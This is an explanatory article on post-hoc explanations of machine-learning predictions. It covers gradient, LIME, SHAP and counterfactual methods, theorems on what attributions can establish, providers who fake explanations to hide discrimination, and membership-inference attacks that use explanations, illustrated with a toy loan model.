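# Explanations of machine-learning predictions: data leakage, manipulation, inconsistency and users' trust

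## What explanation methods compute and why people ask for them

A machine-learning model is a function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted to fit past data. For example, a bank collects records of old loans, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match what the borrowers did. The trained model then returns a prediction for each new applicant, either a class such as "will repay" or a score that the bank compares with a threshold. People can read very small models directly, but most models in use are far too large for that. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses a toy neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and even that network has 941 weights.

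A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction, produced by a separate procedure after the model has been trained. Most such explanations are local, meaning that they concern one prediction (why this applicant got this score) rather than the model's overall behaviour. The two main forms are feature attributions, which list each input feature's contribution to the prediction as a number, and counterfactual explanations, which give a changed version of the input, usually close to the original, that would have received a different prediction. People wanted explanations before these methods existed. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) recall in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had an explanation component. Post-hoc methods made explanations more convenient because they put no limit on the model's complexity and do not require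 its owner to disclose the model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) write in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that many researchers proposed them for this reason as a way to meet legal duties of transparency.

A small loan model makes the methods easy to compare. A bank scores each applicant by multiplying two numbers, x1 and x2 (for example, income and length of credit history, in arbitrary units), and approves the loan if the score is at least 3. An applicant at (2, 1) scores 2, so the bank refuses the loan. Because the full model is known, a reader can check every explanation of the refusal by hand.

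### Gradient methods

The gradient of a score gives the rate at which the score changes as each input increases and the others stay fixed. If the score is x1 times x2, the rate for x1 is x2 and the rate for x2 is x1, so the gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 2). Adding 0.1 to x2 at that point raises the score by 0.2, twice as much as adding 0.1 to x1.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to image classifiers. They replaced the network's class score near a given image with a straight-line approximation, took the slope for every pixel, and displayed the sizes of the slopes as a picture called a saliency map. One backward pass through the network yields all the slopes, so the method needs little computation. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarser, related method that uses the gradients flowing into a network's last convolutional layer to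 highlight the image regions that matter for a class.

A gradient describes how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's features, but it does not divide the score among them. A common first attempt to divide it, multiplying each slope by the feature's value, gives (2, 2) for the loan applicant, which adds up to 4 when the score is only 2. Gradients are also zero wherever a function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets no credit for the output. The gradient of the bank's yes-or-no decision, unlike that of the score, is also zero for the applicant at (2, 1), because a tiny change to x1 or x2 still leaves the applicant refused.

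Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient along a whole path. The user picks a baseline, a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. The method then walks in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x and computes, for each feature i,

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

that is, the distance the feature travels times its average slope on the way. From the baseline (0, 0), the loan applicant's path runs through the points (2α, α). The slope for x1 along it is α, which averages 1/2, and x1 travels 2, so its attribution is 1. The slope for x2 is 2α, which averages 1, and x2 travels 1, so its attribution is also 1. The two sum to 2, the difference between the score at the applicant and the score at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for any model smooth enough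 for the integral to make sense.

They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable-sounding axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four other sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods.

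### LIME

Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the ability to send the model inputs and read its answers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Make many altered copies of the input.
2. Query the model on each copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
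4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted results, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L is the sum, over the altered copies, of the weight π times the squared difference between the predictions of f and g. Ω penalises complexity, for example by capping the number of words an explanation may list.

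Suppose LIME makes four altered copies of the loan applicant: (1.9, 0.9), (2.1, 0.9), (1.9, 1.1) and (2.1, 1.1). Their scores are 1.71, 1.89, 2.09 and 2.31. All four are equally far from (2, 1), so LIME weights them equally. The best-fitting line has slopes 1 and 2, which match the gradient, and LIME finds them using only the model's inputs and outputs.

But the result depends on how the copies are altered. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues delete words or grey out patches. If we switch off the loan features by setting them to zero, the four possible copies are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), with scores 0, 0, 0 and 2. With equal weights, the best line now starts at −0.5 and adds 1 for each feature that is present. The coefficients have changed from (1, 2) to (1, 1), and the line gives the actual applicant 1.5, while the model gives 2. Giving more weight to copies closer to the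 applicant reduces this difference but cannot eliminate it.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged such limits. If the model's output curves sharply even near the input, no straight line describes it faithfully. Some behaviour also depends on features that the explanation cannot represent. For example, switching patches on and off cannot show that a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone. They suggested estimating how well the line fits and showing users that estimate alongside the explanation.

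### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of object: a base value plus one number for each feature that is present. They asked which method of this kind has three properties. The numbers must add up exactly to the model's output (local accuracy). A feature missing from the input must get zero (missingness). And if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are doing, its number must not fall (consistency). Only one formula satisfies all three, and it is an old one from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the members. The Shapley value of feature i is

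φ(i) = Σ over all sets S without i of [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, s is the size of S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is what feature i adds on joining the set. The first is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i, so the whole sum is the average contribution over every order.

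The baseline (0, 0) stands in for unknown features, and we can add the loan applicant's two features in either order. If we add x1 first, the score stays at 0, and adding x2 then raises it to 2. If we add x2 first, the score again stays at 0, and adding x1 raises it to 2. Each feature therefore adds 0 in one order and 2 in the other, which average to Shapley values of (1, 1).

Integrated Gradients gave the same pair for this model, but it can differ from the Shapley values for others. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x1, x2), the smaller of two inputs, at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is the smaller input all along the path, while the Shapley values are one half each. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

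SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is Lundberg and Lee's method for applying the formula to real models. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output given the known features, then usually approximate that average by treating the features as independent of one another. A different baseline or reference population would give different values. Evaluating every set of features quickly becomes impractical, because the number of sets doubles with each feature and exceeds a billion at 30 features. Kernel SHAP therefore samples sets and fits a weighted line, as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the coefficients are Shapley values. Those weights force the line to match the model's output both when every feature is off and when every feature is on, which closes the gap that LIME left in the loan example.

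SHAP is now widely used in UK finance. In the survey of 118 firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 81% of those using AI used some explanation method. The most common were general rankings of feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%).

### Counterfactual explanations

Reading (1, 1) as advice would mislead an applicant, because the two features have equal shares in the score but raising x2 by half a unit has the same effect as raising x1 by a whole unit. The applicant would be approved if x1 rose to 3 or if x2 rose to 1.5. These are counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues proposed giving them to people in plain sentences, for example, that the bank denied the loan because the applicant's income was £30,000 and would have offered one at £45,000.

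To find such a statement, they hold the model fixed and search for a new input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ lies from the real input x. The search repeats with larger and larger λ until the output is close enough to y′. A great deal hangs on d. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the changes to all features after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people. In raw units, the loan applicant's nearest approval is x2 at 1.5, a step of 0.5 against a step of 1 for x1. Suppose, though, that x1 typically varies by 1 among applicants and x2 by only 0.2. The step in x2 then costs 2.5, the step in x1 still costs 1, and the "closest" explanation becomes x1 at 3.

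In the law-school network, scaling the distance measure changed the counterfactuals. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an entrance score of 18.3, an unscaled distance gave the useless result that a grade average of 8.4 would have led to a typical prediction. The recommended scaling left the grade average unchanged and raised the entrance score to 34.9. The network had also learned a bias against black students, and the counterfactuals for the black students in the example changed their race to white as well as changing their entrance score. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the prediction depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the prediction is independent of race, because other counterfactuals for the same person may change it.

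All of these methods describe the model, not the world outside it. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy, and post-hoc methods address only the first question. An applicant who raises x1 to 3 will pass the bank's test, whether or not the loan has become safer.

### Who asks, and what the provider wants

The provider is the organisation that runs the model and issues the explanations. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where the giver and the receiver of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where they do not.

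Developers want explanations that help them find out what is wrong with a model, and the provider wants that too. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which comes from the message headers and happened to appear almost entirely in the atheism posts in the training data. The accuracy figure gave no sign of this problem. Explanations were mostly used for this kind of debugging, at least in the early years. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations and found that engineers used explanations to debug models far more often than organisations showed them to the people affected. Reasons for this difference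 included explanations that clashed with experts' judgment and a fear of exposing private data.

Doctors, loan officers and others who decide with a model's help want to know when to rely on it. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes a doctor who needs an overview of a risk model when starting to use it and, later, the reasons for its prediction about a particular patient. These users' interests conflict mildly with the provider's. Martens and colleagues list winning acceptance for a system and exposing its faulty reasoning among the main purposes of explanations, but an explanation that serves one purpose may defeat the other.

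Auditors and regulators want to check the model as a whole and hold the firm responsible for it. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that global explanations matter more to auditors and regulators, while a customer asking about a credit decision needs a local one. The firm under review wants to pass, so it has a motive to make its model look as good as possible.

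People whom a model has turned down have the most at stake. Wachter and colleagues say they have three aims: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change next time. (Whether the law entitles them to any of this is a separate matter.) Serving each aim has a drawback for the provider. A useful counterfactual shows the next applicant which number to inflate and reveals part of the model. The points (3, 1) and (2, 1.5), for example, both lie exactly on the bank's approval boundary. An explanation that helps someone contest a refusal may expose discrimination. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. This is true of the model, but the bank leaves out that the model would have approved her had she been a man.

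Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that a provider in this position has no incentive to give true insight at all. This claim is hard to reject in a dispute over discrimination, but it seems too strong as a general rule. Lenders also want good customers to come back, and one of the companies that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed needed explanations to answer customers' complaints.

The people whose records were used to train the model usually don't ask for explanations, but it is in their interest that explanations given to others reveal nothing about them.

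### Four problems and the evidence on them

These conflicts, and the mathematics of the methods, lead to four problems. Explanations can leak information about the training data or the model that the provider meant to keep private. Providers can use explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair, and applicants can use them to game the model by learning which features to adjust. Two methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, as (1, 2) and (1, 1) do for the loan refusal. Users may find an explanation convincing without getting any better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

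The evidence on these problems comes from theorems, attack experiments, benchmark measurements and user experiments, which support different kinds of conclusions. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions and no others. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result, for example, assumes that a way of filling in missing features has been chosen, and a different choice changes the unique answer. An attack experiment shows that something is possible for an attacker with a certain kind of access. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fifteen explanation methods reveal about who or what was in the training data, using models that classified small photographs and traffic signs. Its results show a danger, but they don't provide a rate for banks or show how often anyone tries such an attack. Benchmark measurements do provide rates, but only for the datasets and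 models tested. A user experiment records what particular people did in one task, often with little at stake, and a loan officer with a queue of real applicants may behave differently.

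## Mathematical results on what an explanation can establish

People who receive an explanation usually want to conclude something from it. A rejected loan applicant might want to conclude that a higher income would have helped, that the bank ignored their sex, or that the refusal was a mistake. Researchers have proved several theorems about when such conclusions follow.

### What attributions reveal about changing a feature

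An applicant who sees a large positive attribution for income may infer that more income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference is unsafe for every attribution method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is the property already seen in Integrated Gradients: the attributions add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its output at the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a whole population, as in SHAP). Linearity concerns models whose score is a sum of functions of one feature each, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + and so on. A method is linear if it gives each feature in such a model the attribution it would give that feature's function alone. For these additive models, the two properties together determine every attribution:

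attribution of feature i = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ over the baseline

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The formula uses the function's value at the applicant and its average over the baseline. It does not use the function's slope near the applicant, which someone needs to know before changing a feature.

Suppose three banks each score applicants by adding x2 to a function of x1, and each explains its scores relative to the baseline (0, 0). At bank A, the function is x1. At bank B, it rises from 0 to 3 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 1 for each further unit of x1. At bank C, it falls from 5 to 1 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, and equals x1 after that. An applicant with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 scores 3 at all three banks.

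| Bank | Attribution of x1 | Score if x1 rises from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | −3 | 4 |

Banks A and B give the same explanation, but raising x1 helps the applicant at one bank and hurts them at the other. The attributions for banks A and C have opposite signs, even though both banks treat the applicant identically for any x1 above 1.

The theorem generalises this example. A user wants to choose between two hypotheses about how the output changes as one feature varies within some range around the applicant's value, for example that it rises or that it falls. Whatever rule the user applies to the attributions, its worst-case probabilities of being right under the two hypotheses add up to at most 1. A coin flip that ignores the explanation also achieves a sum of 1.

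The proof uses pairs of models like banks A and B. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model with both. It can be built by keeping the function fixed inside the range and tilting it outside until its average over the baseline gives the desired attribution. Doing this for each hypothesis produces two models with the same attribution. If the rule outputs "rises" with probability p for that attribution, it is right with probability p on one model and 1 − p on the other.

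This requires two assumptions. The baseline must put some weight outside the range around the applicant, since otherwise there is nothing to tilt. The class of possible models must include the tilted functions, as it does for neural networks of reasonable size. The proof covers the version of SHAP that most software computes, which fills in missing features independently of the known ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the other version but did not prove it.

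The theorem does not apply to linear models, because a linear function's behavior near the applicant determines its behavior everywhere. It also does not apply to gradients if the change in the feature is small enough. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines the cases in between by asking how much information an explanation adds for a user who already knows the model's function class. Common explanations add nothing under weak assumptions about the model, but they become informative once the user can assume that it is simple or robust.

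A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether attributions mislead people about the models that training usually produces. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then checked the predictions by changing the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better on the images. These results suggest that the problem isn't limited to contrived examples, though they come from small networks and standard research datasets.

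### Why querying the model avoids the result

The theorem limits what a user can learn from the attributions alone. A user who can also submit inputs can test directly how the model behaves near the applicant. Raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 gives a score of 3.1 at bank A and 2.9 at bank B, so one query is enough to distinguish the two models.

In general a few queries could miss a narrow spike in the output, so a guarantee needs some limit on how steep the model can be. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L per unit of a feature. To find out whether moving the feature by up to δ can change the output by ε or more, the user tries n random values in that range and reports a change if any of them shows one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this test never raises a false alarm and detects a real change with probability at least

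1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and the same task takes roughly 20,000 queries for ten features. The negative result for SHAP and Integrated Gradients holds even when steepness is limited, because the proof can use gently sloping functions. However, allowing queries is risky for the provider, since a user with enough of them can copy the model, and other theorems show that gradients make some networks even easier to copy.

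### Each method describes a different neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common explanation methods all fit a simple function to the model around the input, as LIME does explicitly. The methods differ in their neighbourhood (the altered copies of the input used for the fit) and their loss (how they measure the mismatch between the simple function and the model). Some compare the outputs of the two functions, and others compare their slopes.

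| Method | Altered copies of the input | Compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small random shifts | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad (an averaged gradient) | Larger random shifts | Slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with random shifts) | Larger random shifts | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | All features scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | All features scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
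| LIME | Features switched on or off, with more weight on copies near the original | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Features switched on or off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature switched at a time | Outputs |

Grad-CAM and several other methods do not fit this scheme.

The scheme explains why the refused applicant at (2, 1), whose score was x1 times x2, could receive both (1, 2) and (1, 1) as explanations. Each explanation corresponds to a line that is accurate in the neighbourhood used to produce it. The gradient's line through the applicant is x1 + 2·x2 − 2. The Shapley values give each feature a credit of 1, and spreading these credits over two units of x1 and one unit of x2 gives the line x1/2 + x2. For a small change to (2.1, 1.1), the model returns 2.31, the gradient's line 2.3 and the Shapley line 2.15. At the baseline (0, 0), the model and the Shapley line both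 return 0, while the gradient's line returns −2.

Han and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this, a result they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any function in the simple class can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least d. This is because the explanation is itself a member of the simple class, so it errs by at least d at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood containing that input. If the model belongs to the simple class, d is zero and the theorem places no limit on the explanation's accuracy.

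This is a weaker result than Bilodeau and colleagues', since the bad neighbourhood may be far from anything the user cares about. It is useful in practice because it requires people to specify the neighbourhood before they compare methods. Han and colleagues tested this on data about life expectancy and home-equity loans. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the explanations were judged by setting features to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they were judged by adding random noise to the features. If a benchmark uses only one of these tests, that choice partly determines which methods score best.

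One recommendation is to use methods that recover the model exactly when the model is simple. For a linear model with continuous inputs, gradients return the weights, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. By this criterion gradients are preferable, but only for users who want to know how changing a feature would affect the prediction. Users who want to divide the score among the features need the multiplied values.

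### The bouncer problem

All these results assume that the provider computed the explanation from the real model. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, consider a provider that lies, like a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and gives another reason. They divide the features into permitted and forbidden ones, the latter including age and sex. The provider makes each decision with a model that uses both kinds. It then invents a second model that uses only permitted features and reaches the same decision for the person concerned. The explanation it gives is an accurate account of this second model.

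For any one person, there is always a model that uses only the permitted features and gives the decision that person received. Exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules on those features do this, because reversing all of a rule's answers turns one that agrees with the decision into one that does not. The person can check that the explanation fits their record and the decision, but an invented model of this kind passes both checks, so nobody can detect the lie from one explanation.

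Suppose the bank secretly requires a score of 4 from women and 3 from men. A woman at (2, 1.5) scores 3, and the bank refuses her, explaining that applicants need a 4. She cannot refute this alone, but she can if she meets a man at (2, 1.5) whom the bank approved. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people, whose permitted features match but whose decisions differ, an incoherent pair. They prove that a model has an incoherent pair exactly when it uses forbidden features. If decisions depend only on permitted features, people who match on those features always get the same decision. Conversely, if no incoherent pair exists, changing the forbidden features never changes a decision.

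In the worst case, finding a pair means searching every possible input. To see how hard it is in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records and treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They then replaced these features in one person's record with another person's values. Replacing all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, and replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. They calculate that an investigator would need between 160 and 2,555 pairs to be 99% confident of catching such a model, but those numbers correspond to 99.9% confidence, and 99% takes about 107 to 1,704. Either range is feasible for a regulator but not for a single applicant, especially if the provider limits queries.

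The comparison also depends on knowing every permitted feature. A bank that uses undisclosed features can always blame the difference on one of them. Le Merrer and Trédan demonstrated the lie on decision trees, and other researchers have faked LIME and SHAP explanations in experiments.

### Showing that a decision was mistaken

Even an honest explanation may not help someone overturn a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make a lender reverse a refusal by its own standards. If the lender's policy is to approve everyone whose probability of repaying exceeds a threshold, refusing someone whose true features put them above it is a mistake.

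Counterfactuals seem to offer evidence of such mistakes. For example, a decision tree trained on the German credit data refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved 1,382. The applicant can fairly object that such similar requests deserve the same answer. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if this objection is right, the model is wrong about one of the two requests. But the mistake may be the hypothetical approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344.

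They confirm this with a simple model. Let x be the true probability of repayment and 0.5 the approval threshold. The model estimates the probability as 2x up to x = 0.5 and as 2 − 2x above it. At x = 0.2 it estimates 0.4 and correctly refuses the person. At x = 0.26 it estimates 0.52 and wrongly approves. The person at 0.2 could be told that they would have been approved at 0.26, but they would still have no grounds to contest the refusal.

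A LIME explanation can establish even less. If a feature should raise the probability but LIME gives it a negative slope, and LIME's line fits the model closely enough, then at least one probability estimate nearby is wrong, though all the decisions nearby may still be right. In the same example, the estimate falls as x rises around x = 0.6, but the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. Anchors, a method that lists feature values that nearly guarantee the decision in the neighbourhood, has the same limit as counterfactuals.

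These theorems matter less if the applicant only has to get the decision reviewed. Huang and Grote (2026) set that lower standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, where evidence is sufficient if it shows a serious possibility of error. A counterfactual showing that the applicant would have been approved for a larger loan might well meet it. Freiesleben and colleagues deal only with factual mistakes, so discrimination is a separate matter. A counterfactual showing that a white applicant with the same record would have got the interview is strong evidence of discrimination, whether or not the model's estimate was accurate.

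Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models. For example, a provider could just as well have deployed any of a hundred models, of which 30 approve the applicant and 70 refuse. At least 30 of the models are then wrong about this person, whatever the right answer is. This shows that the provider's procedure is unreliable for the applicant, but not that the refusal was wrong. Another is evidence that the model has no input for, such as a student's early drafts when a system has flagged an essay as cheating. They also prove that using more evidence does not increase the average number of mistakes, but the proof counts wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equally, so it holds only for a decision threshold of one half.

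What-if access helps most with the remaining kind, an error in the applicant's record. It lets the applicant submit a limited number of altered inputs and see the model's answers. Suppose the bank has recorded the refused applicant at (2, 1), but the true values are (2, 1.5). The applicant submits the true values, gets a score of 3, and learns that the error caused the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the refusal was then a mistake, assuming the model decides correctly when its inputs are correct. That is a strong assumption, but a bank that denied it would be admitting that its model can make wrong decisions even with correct inputs. The applicant still has to see the record and prove the true values. Huang and Grote point out that, for plain clerical errors, it is simpler for the bank to show people their records and ask them to check.

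### When the parties' interests conflict

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations cannot serve their legal purpose when the provider and the recipient want different things. A complicated model, they say, has no unique internal reason for a decision, so every explanation depends on choices. The provider chooses the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and, for methods such as SHAP, the reference data. The provider can therefore steer the explanation without stating anything false.

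In the original loan model, the applicant at (2, 1) has Shapley values of (1, 1) when the baseline is (0, 0). The values are (0, 2) when the baseline is (2, 0), and (2, 0) when it is (0, 1). The bank can therefore assign the whole score to either feature by choosing the baseline.

Bordt and colleagues then consider whether an outside examiner could keep the provider honest. An examiner with little access can check only that the explanation is consistent with the decision. If the examiner has enough access to do more, testing the decisions directly works better and makes the explanation redundant. They conclude that society should require models that people can read directly wherever it is unwilling to leave the provider any discretion.

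The best reply is Huang and Grote's proposal that the person affected should choose which counterfactuals to test, over several queries. They agree that contesting a decision is adversarial and that a provider can pick whichever true counterfactuals suit it. Under their proposal, a woman the bank refused could ask what would have happened to a man with her record, whether or not the bank wanted to discuss it. Unlike an attribution, the answer is a claim about a particular decision, so someone can later find it to be false.

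This reply defends people's access to the model more than the explanations that providers write, since asking the model what it would decide in another case is close to the direct testing that Bordt and colleagues recommend. It also depends on honest answers. The bank that secretly requires a 4 from women could answer her query with its invented model and tell her that it would have refused a man too. Someone would have to compare the bank's answers with its real decisions to expose this. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate in such cases.

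Testing one feature at a time can miss discrimination. A model might refuse a black woman, and still refuse her if she were white or if she were a man, but approve her if she were a white man. Testing every combination of changes takes seven queries for three yes-or-no features and 63 for six. But people can learn more about the model and its training data with each query, so protecting privacy requires a limit. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge should help people choose which queries to make.

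## Attack experiments that recover training records and private inputs

A provider that answers queries and explains its answers may reveal information about people other than the one asking. In a membership inference attack, someone who already holds a record works out whether it was in the training data. This alone can do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on heart patients, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour had a heart condition. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker recovers all or part of a record they do not have.

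### How to score a membership attack

A membership attack scores each record and flags those that pass a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members (records that were in the training data) that the attack flags. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Flagging at random makes the two rates equal.

One attack on a model of home-equity loans had a true-positive rate of 5.13% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Given 1,000 members (records in the training data) and 1,000 non-members, it would flag about 51 members and 10 non-members, so about 84% of its flags would be correct. The attack misses almost 95% of members, but it is a real privacy risk for the few it finds.

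A flag is less reliable when members are rare. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, 1,000 members come with 99,000 non-members. The attack would flag 990 of those non-members, and only 5% of its flags would be correct. An attacker who searches a large population therefore needs a much lower false-positive rate, and many recent experiments use 0.1%.

Older experiments reported average accuracy, which can hide a serious leak. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attack studies, gives the example of an attack that identifies 1% of the training records with very high confidence and guesses about the rest. Its average accuracy is barely above 50%, so it looks harmless.

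### The variance of the explanation

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) was the first paper to test whether explanations reveal whether a record was in the training data. Training tends to move the decision boundary away from the training records, leaving them in regions where the model is confident and its output changes little. Gradients are small there, so the numbers in a gradient explanation lie close together. The attack computes the variance of those numbers and, if it is low, classifies the record as part of the training data.

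The effect is easy to calculate for a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability p. Its gradient is p(1 − p) times the weights. This factor is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the gradient is about 24 times smaller for the record with p = 0.99, and its variance is almost 600 times smaller.

In this model, p determines the size of the gradient, so the explanation gives no new information to an attacker who already sees p. It helps the attacker only if the provider hides p and returns just a label and an explanation. Shokri and colleagues partly had this case in mind, since some services may work this way.

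The researchers ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets, and half the records in each attack came from the model's training data. The gradient attack worked on two datasets, a set of shoppers' purchases with 600 yes-or-no features and a set of Texas hospital stays with 6,170. It was ineffective on two sets of photographs, where the variance differed too much between images. It did no better than guessing on census records and the records of diabetic patients, which have only about a hundred features each. Attacks that used the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its prediction is) also did no better than guessing on these records, probably because the models had not overfitted, that is, memorised details of their training data that don't carry over to new cases. In tests on artificial data, gradient size was related to membership in the training data mainly when the data had between about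 1,000 and 10,000 features.

The attack also failed against LIME and SmoothGrad, which average the model's behaviour over many altered inputs. Shokri and colleagues conjectured that such methods resist membership inference because the altered inputs do not resemble real data, and training does little to determine how the model behaves on them. They argued that if a model has memorised its training records, an explanation of its predictions should reflect that, so they did not see this resistance as a strength.

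A single threshold for everyone is crude, because some records produce high-variance explanations whether or not the model has seen them. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, set a separate standard for each record:

1. Train many shadow models, which are the attacker's own imitations of the target model, half of them with the record and half without it.
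2. Explain the record's prediction under each shadow model and compute the variance of each explanation.
3. Fit one bell curve to the variances from models that saw the record and another to the rest.
4. Get the target model's explanation and compute how much more probable its variance is under the first curve than under the second.

They also tried using the sum of the attributions' absolute values instead of the variance. The target models were image classifiers pre-trained on a large public collection and fine-tuned on a smaller one. The attacks aimed to identify members of the smaller collection. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with gradient times input as the explanation.

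| Attack | True positives at 0.1% false positives | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One variance threshold for all records | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| Variance, judged record by record | 2.5% | 12.0% |
| Absolute size, judged record by record | 9.3% | 15.6% |
| Model's loss, judged record by record | 5.4% | 9.5% |

The first attack performs almost exactly at chance in these columns, so most of the improvement came from a better statistical test of the same explanations. The explanation attacks' advantage over the loss attack is more worrying because only the loss attack needs the record's true label.

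Other settings were much safer. When an approximation of SHAP replaced gradient times input, the record-by-record variance attack found 0.12% of CIFAR-10 members at 0.1% false positives, again chance level. For a model that classified traffic signs, even the attack on absolute size ranked a random member above a random non-member only 50 to 52% of the time. On photographs of food, the same attack found about 20% of members with gradient times input, but that figure varied by 14 percentage points between runs.

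### The distance to a counterfactual

If training pushes members away from the decision boundary, a member should need a larger change than a non-member to get a different decision. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel used this idea to attack services that give counterfactual explanations. The attacker submits a record, receives a counterfactual and measures the distance between the two. A long distance suggests that the record is a member. A more refined version compares how probable that distance would be for a member and for a non-member.

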